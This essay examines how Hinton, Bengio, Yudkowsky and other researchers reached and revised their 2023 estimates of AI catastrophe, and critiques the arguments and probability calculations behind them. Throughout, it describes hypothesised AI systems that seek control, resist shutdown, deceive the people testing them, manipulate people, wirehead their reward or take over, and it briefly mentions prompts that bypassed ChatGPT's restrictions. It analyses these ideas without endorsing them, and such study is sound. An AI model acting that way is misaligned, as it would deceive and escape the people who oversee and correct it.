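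The comparison of connections also leaves out how much data each learner has had. A 75-year-old has lived for about 2.4 billion seconds, so a brain with 100 trillion connections has roughly 40,000 for every second of experience. A language model has far fewer connections and is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The two therefore probably learn differently, and a person needs much less material to pick up a language. Hinton told Robinson that better networks might learn from far less data. He also grants that the brain runs on about 30 watts, much less power than a large model needs. Digital learning is better at absorbing and copying huge amounts of information, but the comparison doesn't show that it is better at everything.

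Hinton had considered part of this argument long before it alarmed him. He told Robinson that researchers would be able to train a trillion weights within five years, and that this might be enough to surpass a brain with a thousand trillion if the machine had a better learning rule. His figure for the brain was ten times higher then, which shows how rough these counts are. By 2023 there were models with about a trillion weights, and he thought their abilities supported his passing speculation.

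### From better learning to losing control

Superior learning alone doesn't make an AI system dangerous, so Hinton's argument also depends on subgoals, the intermediate aims a system adopts to reach its main one. He argued that people will let AI systems set their own subgoals because this makes the systems more efficient, and that a capable system will tend to seek control because control helps with almost any goal. He told The Spectator that a baby who repeatedly drops a spoon to make its mother pick it up is learning how useful control is. At a conference in early May, he said that a machine that has read every novel and all of Machiavelli could manipulate people into doing what it cannot do itself.

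Hinton also argued from evolution that if several AGI systems exist and some copy themselves more than others, the best copiers will come to dominate, and being kind to humans may not help them copy. His argument assumes systems that can reproduce and compete without people stopping them. GPT-4 was far from able to do this in ARC Evals' tests.

Bostrom had already made much the same subgoal argument in his book, where a machine with a harmless goal gathers resources and makes sure nobody can turn it off. The argument also depends on developers failing to shape the system's goals, and Hinton offers no proof that they will fail. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) quotes him as saying that the research question is how to prevent machines from ever wanting control, and that "nobody knows the answer". That is a good reason to do the research, but we can't infer from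 it how likely the research is to succeed.

### The numbers he gave in 2023

Hinton was often quoted on the risk of AI catastrophe but was reluctant to give a number. When the CBS interviewer asked him in March for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said it was somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent, laughed, and added that it was "not inconceivable". News reports often quoted only the last phrase. Five weeks later an interviewer for The Spectator asked how likely AI was to wipe out billions of people, a less extreme outcome. Hinton said he didn't want to give a number. When pressed, he gave what he called a very sloppy summary of Pascal: if you have two alternatives and understand very little about what is going on, you should say 50 per cent. He gave no time frame for either answer.

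The 50% is hardly an estimate, because it comes from counting the alternatives and giving each the same probability, and the count depends on how one describes them. If the alternatives are that AI kills humanity or doesn't, each gets a half. If they are that AI kills humanity, rules over it, or stays under its control, each gets a third, so the probability of extinction changes with no new evidence.

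Hinton also gave a figure of 10%, probably in 2023. Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations* mentions it as his earlier view in December 2024. By then he put the probability of extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, a range Axios was still quoting in September 2026. The difference between his 50% and 10% figures probably doesn't reflect a steep fall in his estimate, because the 50% expressed ignorance and the 10% was presumably a judgement.

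### The dispute with LeCun over understanding

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, knew the technology as well as Hinton did but was not alarmed. According to VentureBeat, both men had defended deep learning in 2022 against critics who said it had "hit a wall". By November 2023 they were arguing in public about whether language models understand anything. *Disagreement on LLMs* summarizes the exchange, saying that LeCun thought the models mostly regurgitate their training material, while Hinton thought they have a deeper understanding of the world.

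Hinton's argument for his forecast assumes that models gain knowledge from their data. If a model only repeats its training text, then pooling what 10,000 copies have taken in would produce a very large collection of text but would not rival human intelligence.

Critics often point to the falsehoods that chatbots state with confidence. In a talk in Toronto that October, Hinton replied that people make things up all the time too. *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* was Marcus's response to this talk, in which Hinton had criticised him by name. Hinton's reply shows that confabulation can't prove a lack of understanding, since people understand language and still confabulate. But it gives no positive reason to think that the models understand. The joke is better evidence for that, and so is later progress. Models that can complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours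 are hard to describe as mostly repeating their training data, although LeCun could still be right that human-level intelligence needs a different design.

In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Marcus sided with LeCun on the question of understanding, because he thought Hinton had only an intuition. But he thought LeCun had no plausible argument on the risk itself, "just a hope" that things would turn out well.

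In October the computer scientist Andrew Ng suggested that large technology companies were promoting the fear of extinction for their own benefit, and LeCun agreed. According to Business Insider, Hinton replied that this theory didn't fit his decision to leave Google so that he could speak freely. That is a fair answer about his own motives, but it doesn't explain why the heads of AI companies were issuing similar warnings.

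### What moved him, and what let him say so

The explanation from new evidence fits Hinton better than it would fit most people, because he had made forecasts that could turn out wrong. He had said that AI would not arrive before 2070 and that it might take a very long time to handle jokes, and he could name the model that surprised him. He already doubted in 2015 that less intelligent beings can control more intelligent ones, and he repeated his example of a mother and baby almost unchanged in 2023. So the change was mainly in his timeline. It may have gone further, because if copies of an AI can pool what they learn, machines are less likely to stop near the human level, and a wider gap in intelligence would make control harder.

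Hinton shows less sign of imitating others. In his interviews he relied on his own comparison of brains and machines and did not cite other people's probabilities. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reported that his fellow Turing laureates did not quite agree with him when he left Google. But he spoke regularly with his former student Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, whom he described as quite concerned, and he told The New Yorker that he was "a kind of latecomer" to the risks. The subgoal argument had circulated for years before he took it up. His judgement about digital learning should therefore count as largely his own, while his judgement about the danger was partly shared with others. In 2024 he made a similar distinction between his own view and the one he held after allowing for other people's.

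Leaving Google clearly affected what Hinton said. In March, while still an employee, he answered a question about the danger of AGI with "I do a bit". On 1 May he spoke of a significant chance that AI would wipe out humanity and said he had been unable to sleep for months, so he was already badly worried when CBS published its interview. But self-censorship can explain only a few months of quiet. He was also working for Google in 2015, when he told Bostrom, in front of a reporter, that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. He evidently felt free to say something that gloomy, and at the time he expected no AI before 2070.

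## Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, wrote about his change of mind as it happened. In essays published between March and August 2023, his main worry shifted from people who misuse chatbots to AI systems that nobody can control. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, an AI research institute in the city. He was the only one of the three award winners who never took a job with a technology giant (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*).

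### From a remote worry to the pause letter

In January 2016, MIT Technology Review published *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, an interview with Bengio about the danger of intelligent machines. The magazine wrote under the headline that people who worried about this were "misunderstanding the state of computer science", but Bengio was less dismissive than this suggests. When asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI, he replied, "Absolutely." A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* grouped him with LeCun, as someone who thought advanced AI was far from imminent but approved of work on long-term safety.

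A few years later he read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on keeping control of superhuman AI. In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that he understood Russell's argument intellectually but still believed human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He expected AI to turn out well with a few adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons.

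When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed, because the best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. He still thought they lacked deliberate reasoning, which he calls "system 2", as opposed to quick intuition. GPT-4 was visibly better at it, although OpenAI had probably kept much the same design and used more computing power and more or better data. He had also spent over two years on a method of his own that might give AI systems this kind of reasoning. He concluded that his old forecast was badly wrong.

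Yoshua Bengio signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier. At the time, he most feared that people would use chatbots for disinformation and political manipulation. He thought the risk of systems acting against their programmers' aims was also worth studying but harder to predict, and he said it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity.

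Hinton's departure from Google in May led reporters to compare him with Bengio. Bengio's remarks quoted in AI Business were closer to agnosticism than to disagreement. He had heard no solid argument that would convince him to rule out risks of the size Hinton had in mind, and he warned that excessive fear can be paralysing. On 3 May he told O'Brien that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns and that the main difference was his own optimism. He still named misuse as his main concern.

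### How a rogue AI could arise

By 22 May he had written out an argument about losing control. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence in a computer is possible.
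2. A computer that learned as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it would have the digital advantages that Hinton described, such as copies that pool what they learn.
3. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals by rewarding success. Someone could therefore build a superintelligent system that pursues goals on its own.
4. Such a system could do catastrophic harm unless its goals reliably protect people. If someone asked it to fix climate change, it might design a virus that kills much of the population, because humans are the main obstacle.
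5. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee such goals. Once people know how to build superintelligence, they could therefore build a rogue AI.

This shows only that a rogue AI is possible, as Bengio acknowledges. He then describes several ways one might actually appear. The fastest is for someone who wants to kill many people to ask an AI system to do it. Users had found prompts that bypassed ChatGPT's restrictions within months, so he didn't expect built-in rules to stop such a person. Armies and companies might also give their systems more autonomy to beat rivals, and a system might then adopt a harmful subgoal. Or it might discover how to trigger its own reward directly, and could then prioritize maintaining that reward over following any instruction. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which an animal presses a lever for a jolt of pleasure until it starves.

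The danger from malicious people depends heavily on how many have access. Suppose a million people can use such a system and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of turning it to mass murder. The probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

With a thousand users, the risk is about 0.1%. In his next essay, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published on 24 June, Bengio claims that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost as much. That is about right for independent misuse, but not for a flaw shared by every copy of a system, since one copy might then be enough to cause a catastrophe.

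Probably the best objection Bengio answers is that the defenders would have AI too. If most advanced systems are safe and about as capable as the rogue one, they could help detect its viruses and block its attacks on computer networks. Limiting access, as he wants, could weaken that defence. He agrees that a large and diverse set of safe systems would help, but replies that developers must first learn how to make them safe. He most fears a sudden jump, in which someone finds a better algorithm, trains it on the huge computing resources that already exist, and gets a system far more capable than any the defenders have.

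His reply is convincing if progress comes in large jumps. He grants that society has a chance to adapt if progress is gradual, and in that case the objection still largely holds. Research on emergent abilities had not settled which is more likely.

### Where the 20% came from

Bengio gave his best-known figure to the Australian broadcaster ABC in July. "I got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic," he said, as quoted in *P(Doom)*, a page where people bet on the next figure he will give. According to the page's summary, he based the estimate on "several inputs", including a 50% probability that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade and a greater than 50% likelihood that AI or humans would then turn the technology against humanity. A footnote in PrivacyTools' copy of the Wikipedia article on p(doom) lists the same two inputs, with "at scale" added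 to the second.

Multiplying the two probabilities gives more than 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so another factor must have lowered his total to 20%, unless he rounded down.

His June essay suggests what it was. It invites experts to estimate four probabilities, on the assumption that society makes no relevant change to its rules:

- **P_A:** within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
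- **P_B:** given that, someone deliberately instructs it to do something catastrophic.
- **P_C:** given that, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **P_D:** if B or C happens, existing defences protect us anyway.

Bengio then combines them as

risk = P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D).

The middle factor is the probability that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. It passes 50% quite easily, since 30% for each gives 51%. The last factor is the probability that the defences fail, and it can explain the gap. With P_A at 50%, these combinations all give 20%:

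| Probability of B or C | Risk before defences | Probability that defences hold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 60% | 30% | 33% |
| 80% | 40% | 50% |

Bengio's 20% may also have come from averaging several people's estimates. He recommended averaging the final product over many experts' answers, and he had put the questions to some AI researchers himself. Suppose one expert gives 80% for superhuman AI and 30% for its being turned against humanity, and another gives 20% and 80%. Their average inputs are 50% and 55%, which multiply to 27.5%. But their separate products are 24% and 16%, which average 20% without any allowance for defences. It is unclear from the published inputs which calculation he used, or whether the 20% was his own judgement or partly other people's.

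The figure Bengio gave ABC is a probability of catastrophe, not of extinction alone. In the June essay he counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic, along with the death of a large fraction of humanity. If he made the same assumptions for ABC, the figure also excludes any AI that arrives after the first decade and applies only if governments do nothing, though he was urging them to act. P_D covers only existing defences, so the formula leaves out the safe AI systems that he agreed could help.

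Bengio's estimate depended heavily on his timeline. In June he wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had cut his forecast for superhuman intelligence from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. He gave no earlier probability of catastrophe, but if his old forecast implied a 2% chance of such a system within a decade, rather than 50%, his total would have been 0.8%, because the rest of his calculation comes to 40% (20% divided by 50%). The shorter timeline alone could have raised it to 20%, without any change in how dangerous he thought such a system would be.

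Moving from 2% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 49, far more than GPT-4's results could justify for someone with a well-considered forecast. Bengio also had evidence from his own research on reasoning. He admits that he had not thought hard about the subject before, so his old forecast may have been too confident. His new forecast was also rough, since in June he gave 95% confidence to a range of 5 to 20 years and in August he gave the same range 90%.

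### Why he had not worried earlier

On 31 May the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He denies saying this; he had told the BBC that the subject is emotionally challenging for someone who has built a career and an identity around bringing something useful to society. He wrote the August essay partly to explain this.

Bengio had set the risk from AI aside partly because his laboratory's systems were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He also expected human-level AI to look so different from current methods that nobody could design safety measures for it yet. Most of his colleagues had the same arguments. But Bengio thinks he also dismissed the risk because he wanted to feel good about his work. People like to see themselves as contributing to something beneficial, he writes, so they brush aside the thought that they may be helping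 to build something destructive. He says he could not ignore what he felt for his grandson, then 20 months old, and for the many others whose lives might be affected.

Bengio's account is more credible because it is unflattering to him. But he wrote it after changing his mind, and it is better evidence of why he began paying attention to the risk than of how large the risk is. Loving a grandchild gives him more reason to care about a possible catastrophe, but doesn't make one more likely. If professional pride kept his estimate too low before 2023, distress could have pushed it too high afterwards, and he accepts that biases probably still affect his thinking. The idea that self-image biases researchers is also too easy to use against sceptics, since anyone can accuse an AI researcher of protecting his self-image without answering his arguments. Bengio avoids this by asking people on both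 sides to examine their motives.

### New evidence, old arguments and other people

New evidence explains well why Bengio shortened his timeline. He named the systems that surprised him and said what they could do, and the 2016 interview supports his recollection that he once thought advanced AI was far off. New evidence explains less well why he came to fear losing control of AI. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July, says that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. If Bengio was right about LeCun, who did not share his alarm, then a shorter timeline was not always enough to cause alarm.

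No company released a model more capable than GPT-4 between Bengio's post on the pause letter and his essay on rogue AI. He cites Auto-GPT, a program that turned ChatGPT into an agent pursuing goals on the internet, as a sign of how easily people could give such systems autonomy. The main change, though, was that he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable. This was also true when he read Russell's draft, but expecting human-level AI sooner gave him a reason to take the old argument seriously.

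Other people influenced him, but he did not simply follow them. He signed the pause letter a month before Hinton left Google. But he credits a talk by Hinton in May for explaining why digital systems would go beyond human level, and Hinton commented on a draft of the rogue-AI essay. Russell and several AI safety researchers commented on the June essay. His 20% is therefore probably closer to an all-things-considered estimate than to an independent impression, and treating his alarm and Hinton's as two separate judgements counts some of the same reasoning twice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported that he was still giving the same kind of warning in May 2026.

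By his own account, Bengio had not let the possibility of AI catastrophe trouble him while he believed it was a long way off. There is little sign that he had long been worried but felt unable to say so. He had no technology company to offend, and he had spoken publicly for years about job losses, automated weapons and biased data.

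## Eliezer Yudkowsky and near-certain doom in the mainstream press

Eliezer Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for about twenty years when ChatGPT came out. His estimate of the probability of catastrophe did not rise in 2023 because he already thought it nearly certain. He is an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment, and started the website LessWrong, where most of his readers had found him. By the summer of 2023 he had repeated his warnings in *Time*, at the TED conference and on several popular podcasts.

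### An estimate with almost no room to rise

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong saying that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard. He considered survival out of reach and suggested that people working on the problem help humanity die with a little more dignity. Doubling the chance of survival, he wrote, would only take it "from 0% to 0%". Yudkowsky endorsed a clarification that only the title and the last answer were jokes, although the essay appeared on April Fools' Day and Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* calls it half-joking. He had already called the situation "incredibly grim" in an online discussion in November 2021.

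Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds adds one unit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%. He could therefore consider the situation nearly hopeless and still urge people to keep working.

That June he set out his reasons in 43 numbered points in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He said he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, but he thought existing methods could not achieve even that. He thought researchers would probably solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

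Neither essay gives an exact percentage, though people who argued with Yudkowsky in 2023 usually put his estimate at 99% or more. New evidence barely changes an estimate that high. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise a 5% estimate to about 14%, but a 99% estimate only to 99.7%. Yudkowsky could therefore have found GPT-4 very alarming without a noticeable change in his estimate.

By his own account, most of the rise in Yudkowsky's estimate came well before ChatGPT. In the April essay, he recalled working hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50%. In the *Full Transcript* of an interview he gave in February 2023, he dated his alarm to 2015, when it became obvious to him how things would go. Neither recollection shows exactly when he went from 50% to near certainty. He admitted in the interview that he had not seen ChatGPT coming, but he rated the danger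 from it as "Zero" because it was not clever enough to do anything really wrong. He thought GPT-3 had been the larger advance.

### From LessWrong to *Time*

That interview was with Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, which released the 98-minute episode as *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) on 20 February. Co-host Ryan Sean Adams opened by advising people not to listen unless they were ready for an existential crisis. The hosts had planned to finish with questions about cryptocurrency and AI, but dropped them because they no longer seemed worth asking. The episode's YouTube page later showed 294,537 views (Bankless, 2023), many times the few hundred people who might read a technical forum post closely.

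Yudkowsky said he appeared on Bankless because he was burned out and on a sabbatical, so he had time for podcasts. The April essay suggests he also did so because he had tried for a while not to panic people, it hadn't helped, and he now thought it better to speak plainly. By the time of the interview, LessWrong's readers had known for over a year how pessimistic he was, and Bankless brought the same view to a new audience.

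On 29 March, *Time* published Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* online. It responded to the open letter that asked for a six-month pause, which he thought far too short. He wrote that friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing about the risk, said maybe we should not build AGI. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", and he thought such people deserved to hear how bad things were.

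Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

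It is hard to say how many people read the article. One commenter in a forum discussion of it put *Time*'s print readership at 1.6 million, but another was still hoping it would get into the print edition. A third linked to a clip and said the article had come up at a White House press briefing, which would show its reach but not whether any official believed it.

More interviews followed. In the four-hour Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the host proposes reasons why AI might not kill everyone, and Yudkowsky argues that each one fails. Yudkowsky also spoke at length to Lex Fridman. His TED talk that year, "Will Superintelligent AI End the World?", lasted ten minutes, according to Coffey's *AI Endgame*.

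### The argument for near certainty

Yudkowsky's list in *AGI Ruin* is long and, as he admits, poorly organised. Together with the Bankless interview, it comes down to roughly five steps:

1. Someone builds an AI system far more capable than people before anyone has solved alignment. Restraint by the leading laboratories would only delay this, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. Yudkowsky expects five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first.
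2. Training gives the system goals that its developers did not intend. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people use condoms. It gave us a taste for sugar and fat when both were scarce, and we now apply that taste to ice cream. Developers adjust a model until its behaviour scores well, but they have no reliable way to set or inspect what it ends up wanting.
3. Nobody finds and repairs the fault while the system is still weak. A system that understands its situation may behave well in order to deceive the people testing it, and some problems may first appear when it has a real chance of defeating them.
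4. Once the system is strong enough, nobody can correct it. It can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without itself seeking to be shut down, and failed.
5. The system's goals leave no room for people. It does not need to hate anyone. As he told Bankless, "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else".

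The third step depends partly on the claim that abilities carry over to new situations better than good behaviour does. If a system has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail, and training corrects the belief. Nothing similar corrects a goal that happens to fit every training case but would lead to disaster elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks this is why humans could reach the Moon with brains that evolved for a very different life, while their behaviour drifted away from maximising the number of their descendants.

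Yudkowsky says that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on what he calls the first critical try. AI researchers in the 1950s thought a small team could make real progress on language in a summer, and it took about 70 years. Their mistake did no harm because they could keep trying, but if the first dangerous AGI kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.

Yudkowsky's usual example of how an AI could kill everyone involves nanotechnology. The system emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins, then pays someone to mix them, which produces microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at once. He offers this as a minimum, since something cleverer than he is could presumably think of a better plan. Doubting the nanotechnology therefore does not refute his argument, although the argument does need some way for a computer program to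 defeat a whole civilisation.

Yudkowsky often compares the outcome to a game against Stockfish, a chess program that you can expect to win even though you can't predict its moves. The comparison explains well how someone can be sure of a result but vague about the details. But in chess, one player's win is always the other's loss. The comparison therefore assumes the conflict between an AI system's goals and human survival that the second and fifth steps are supposed to establish. A system that cared about people even slightly might leave them the Earth, since it would give up very little by doing so.

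### How certain each step has to be

If all five steps are needed, the probability of extinction by this route is the product of their probabilities, with each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. High confidence in every step can still produce a fairly modest total:

| Probability of each step | Probability of all five |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 99.8% | 99% |

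So a person who is 90% sure of each step should put the total at 59%, which is alarming but far from Yudkowsky's view. To reach 99%, they would need to be about 99.8% sure of each step. Even someone who accepts every other step can't go above 50% if they think there is an even chance that developers will find and fix the fault in weaker systems.

Yudkowsky would probably object to setting up the calculation this way. He thinks several of his points are each enough to defeat whole families of safety proposals, and he sees survival as requiring many things to go right. Suppose it requires five: researchers find a method that works, it works the first time, the leading laboratory uses it, the laboratory keeps its system from being stolen, and someone stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. If each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the probability of survival is 0.5⁵, or about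 3%, and the probability of doom is about 97%.

Both calculations are valid, but they give very different answers because the first assumes that people survive unless a series of things goes wrong, and the second that they die unless a series of things goes right. Much of the dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics is about which assumption is the better starting point.

### Replies to the argument

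Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* two weeks after *AGI Ruin*. He agreed that AI systems could well end up permanently disempowering humanity, and that developers must get alignment right the first time they run a system capable of killing everyone. But he objected that Yudkowsky tends to blur that requirement with the claim that developers can learn little about alignment beforehand. Christiano rejected this claim because researchers can experiment on weaker systems and learn from their failures, much as engineers do in other fields.

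*AGI Ruin* had anticipated part of this. Yudkowsky grants that researchers could deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour early in order to study it, but they would then have to foresee every important problem, reproduce each in a weaker system, and find solutions that still worked in a much stronger one, which he thinks is too much to expect. This is a good reason to doubt that experiments will be enough, but near certainty of catastrophe is justified only if they are almost useless.

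Christiano also expected AI systems to speed up research, including alignment research, well before any of them could overpower humanity. Yudkowsky answers that people cannot safely check the work of a system smarter than they are, because they can't foresee all the consequences of its plans. His argument is stronger for plans to change the world than for research in general. Checking a proof is often much easier than finding one, and some safety research may be similar.

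The evolutionary comparison has drawn at least as much criticism. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because developers can shape training on purpose and natural selection can't. He argued that if humans had been bred for friendliness and obedience over many generations, they might well have turned out friendly and obedient. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, replied to the Bankless episode in March 2023 with *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argued that evolution built a brain that learns, together with some basic rewards, and that people acquire their values over a lifetime rather than directly from evolution. He thought training a model was more like that learning than like evolution, so the gap between genes and human desires shows little about the gap between training and a model's goals.

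Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that training differs from evolution. He replied that human evolution is the only observed case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence, and that the goals came out wrong. But one case cannot support much confidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating from a few observations, gives a two-thirds probability that the next case will turn out the same way. Yudkowsky also says there are deep theoretical reasons to expect the same result, and his near certainty has to come mostly from those.

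The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky about AI years earlier, replied on the same podcast, Bankless. In the episode *We're Not Going to Die*, he discussed whether an AI would improve itself and act as a self-interested agent, and what would happen in a world with many AIs. If many systems are similarly powerful, perhaps the others can restrain a dangerous one. Yudkowsky counters in *AGI Ruin* that sufficiently intelligent systems would make deals with each other and leave humans out.

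Other critics objected more to the size of Yudkowsky's estimate than to his argument. In the forum discussion of the *Time* article, David Mathers said that people who know they are outliers among experts should be wary of extreme action, even after adjusting their estimate for the disagreement. He added that this concern applies less to advising governments, which also hear from experts with more typical views. Truthdig pointed to Yudkowsky's record. He once predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010, and he said his own team would probably build a superintelligence in about 2008 or 2010. These failed predictions don't refute an argument about how training works, but they matter to anyone inclined to accept his figure on trust, because it depends heavily on his own sense of how hard the problem is.

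Yudkowsky agrees that he must be wrong about something. He told Bankless that the hope is that he is wrong in a way that makes the problem easier, which he thinks is unlikely. He compares this to building a rocket for the first time, when mistakes are certain but rarely make the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. This is true of rockets because nearly every possible design fails. The comparison applies to AI only if nearly every possible AGI would kill people, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that.

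Yudkowsky thinks people who know his arguments and still disagree lack a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail against an intelligent attacker. He says a team that doubts computer security is difficult has effectively no chance of producing a secure operating system. This criticism may describe some optimists well, but it doesn't answer Christiano's specific objections.

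Yudkowsky gave Bankless one forecast that events could disprove. He expects superintelligence to kill everyone before weaker AI systems have killed one million people.

### Why the number mattered to the *Time* proposals

Whether the airstrikes are reasonable depends largely on how likely doom is without them. If the policy halved the risk from AI but added ten percentage points to the risk of an equally bad nuclear catastrophe, it would greatly reduce the total risk for someone who puts the risk from AI at 99%, but raise it for someone who puts it at 10%, because halving 10% removes only five points. One commenter on the article argued that the plan makes sense at 99% but is "absolutely insane" for anyone below 20%, as he was.

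Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was only being frank about what it would mean to treat AGI like nuclear weapons. Governments would presumably try diplomacy and sanctions before bombing anything. But in his article he called for force even against countries that had never joined the agreement, which goes further than enforcing a treaty on its signatories.

Readers outside the movement may have cared less about the exact probability. One forum member sent the article to four friends who did not work on AI. The first found it hard to see why AI would want to kill everyone, but favoured slowing down because experts took the possibility seriously. The second wanted safeguards, but found the article overwrought and thought some of its reasoning was missing.

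### How outlets presented him and others with similar views

News sites mostly led with Yudkowsky's demand for a shutdown and his long experience. Business Insider introduced him as a researcher who had warned about AI since the early 2000s and called the article alarming. Slashdot's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down* described him as "widely regarded as a founder of the field". Both descriptions are fair, but a reader could easily conclude that his estimate was typical of people who study the subject.

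Futurism went further and told its readers that Yudkowsky had "the receipts", meaning a survey in which many experts were deeply concerned. Deep concern is much weaker than near certainty, and no median in the 2021 and 2022 surveys of specialists and machine-learning researchers was above 30%. Yudkowsky could cite such surveys as evidence that serious people were worried, but they also show how unusual his estimate was.

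A few others were about as pessimistic. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whose published figure is 99%, had argued in 2020 that people could not fully control advanced AI, so he too reached his position before ChatGPT. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, is harder to place because he is known more for his blunt warnings than for any one probability. He had also publicly discussed Yudkowsky's April 2022 essay, as *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* records, so his alarm is not wholly independent of Yudkowsky's.

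## Alignment researchers who published their numbers

Most people who had studied AI risk for years were less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, and several also published estimates in 2023. An increase in one of their estimates would be better evidence of a real change in belief than a newcomer's first estimate. Among the best known, only Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, reported a large rise in his estimate.

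### The range on the eve of GPT-4

On 13 March 2023, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the estimates he knew of. His post, *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, lists the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at 2%, the philosopher William MacAskill at 3%, Paul Christiano at 10–20%, the average person working on alignment at about 30%, the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35% and Yudkowsky above 90%. Alexander put himself at about 33%, though he admitted going back and forth more than he could justify. He also warned that the list underrepresented pessimists, because he had trouble thinking of other famous ones who had given a number.

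The people who knew the subject best already disagreed widely before they could have reacted to GPT-4's release. Alexander's post explains much of the disagreement. He expected that before anyone built an AI able to kill everyone, there would be systems about as clever as the greatest human scientists and cooperative enough to do useful work. Millions of them could work on alignment, or develop vaccines against a dangerous virus before a hostile system could use it. He thought this help would probably arrive in time.

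The pessimistic case is the same except that some of the helpers are only pretending to cooperate, as Yudkowsky fears. A system trained to make cake might have the goal of making a crystal of sugar and fat that no human would find interesting, and go on making cake until nobody could stop it. If people asked it to solve alignment, it could give them a convincing but flawed answer.

Which case is right depends partly on whether AI systems become single-minded before or after they are clever enough to help with alignment, and on how much easier it is to check a solution than to find one. Alexander was fairly optimistic about both, but he did not calculate his 33% from them.

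### Aaronson's 2%

Aaronson was spending the year at OpenAI, working on safety measures such as watermarks for AI-generated text. His 2% began as a misunderstanding. He had written that he might accept a risk of existential catastrophe as high as 0.02 in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and some readers took this as his estimate of the risk from AI. Another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, then asked him why he thought the risk was only 2%.

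In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson replied that his answer depended crucially on the question. He gave a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. A number that readers had wrongly attributed to him may have influenced his choice.

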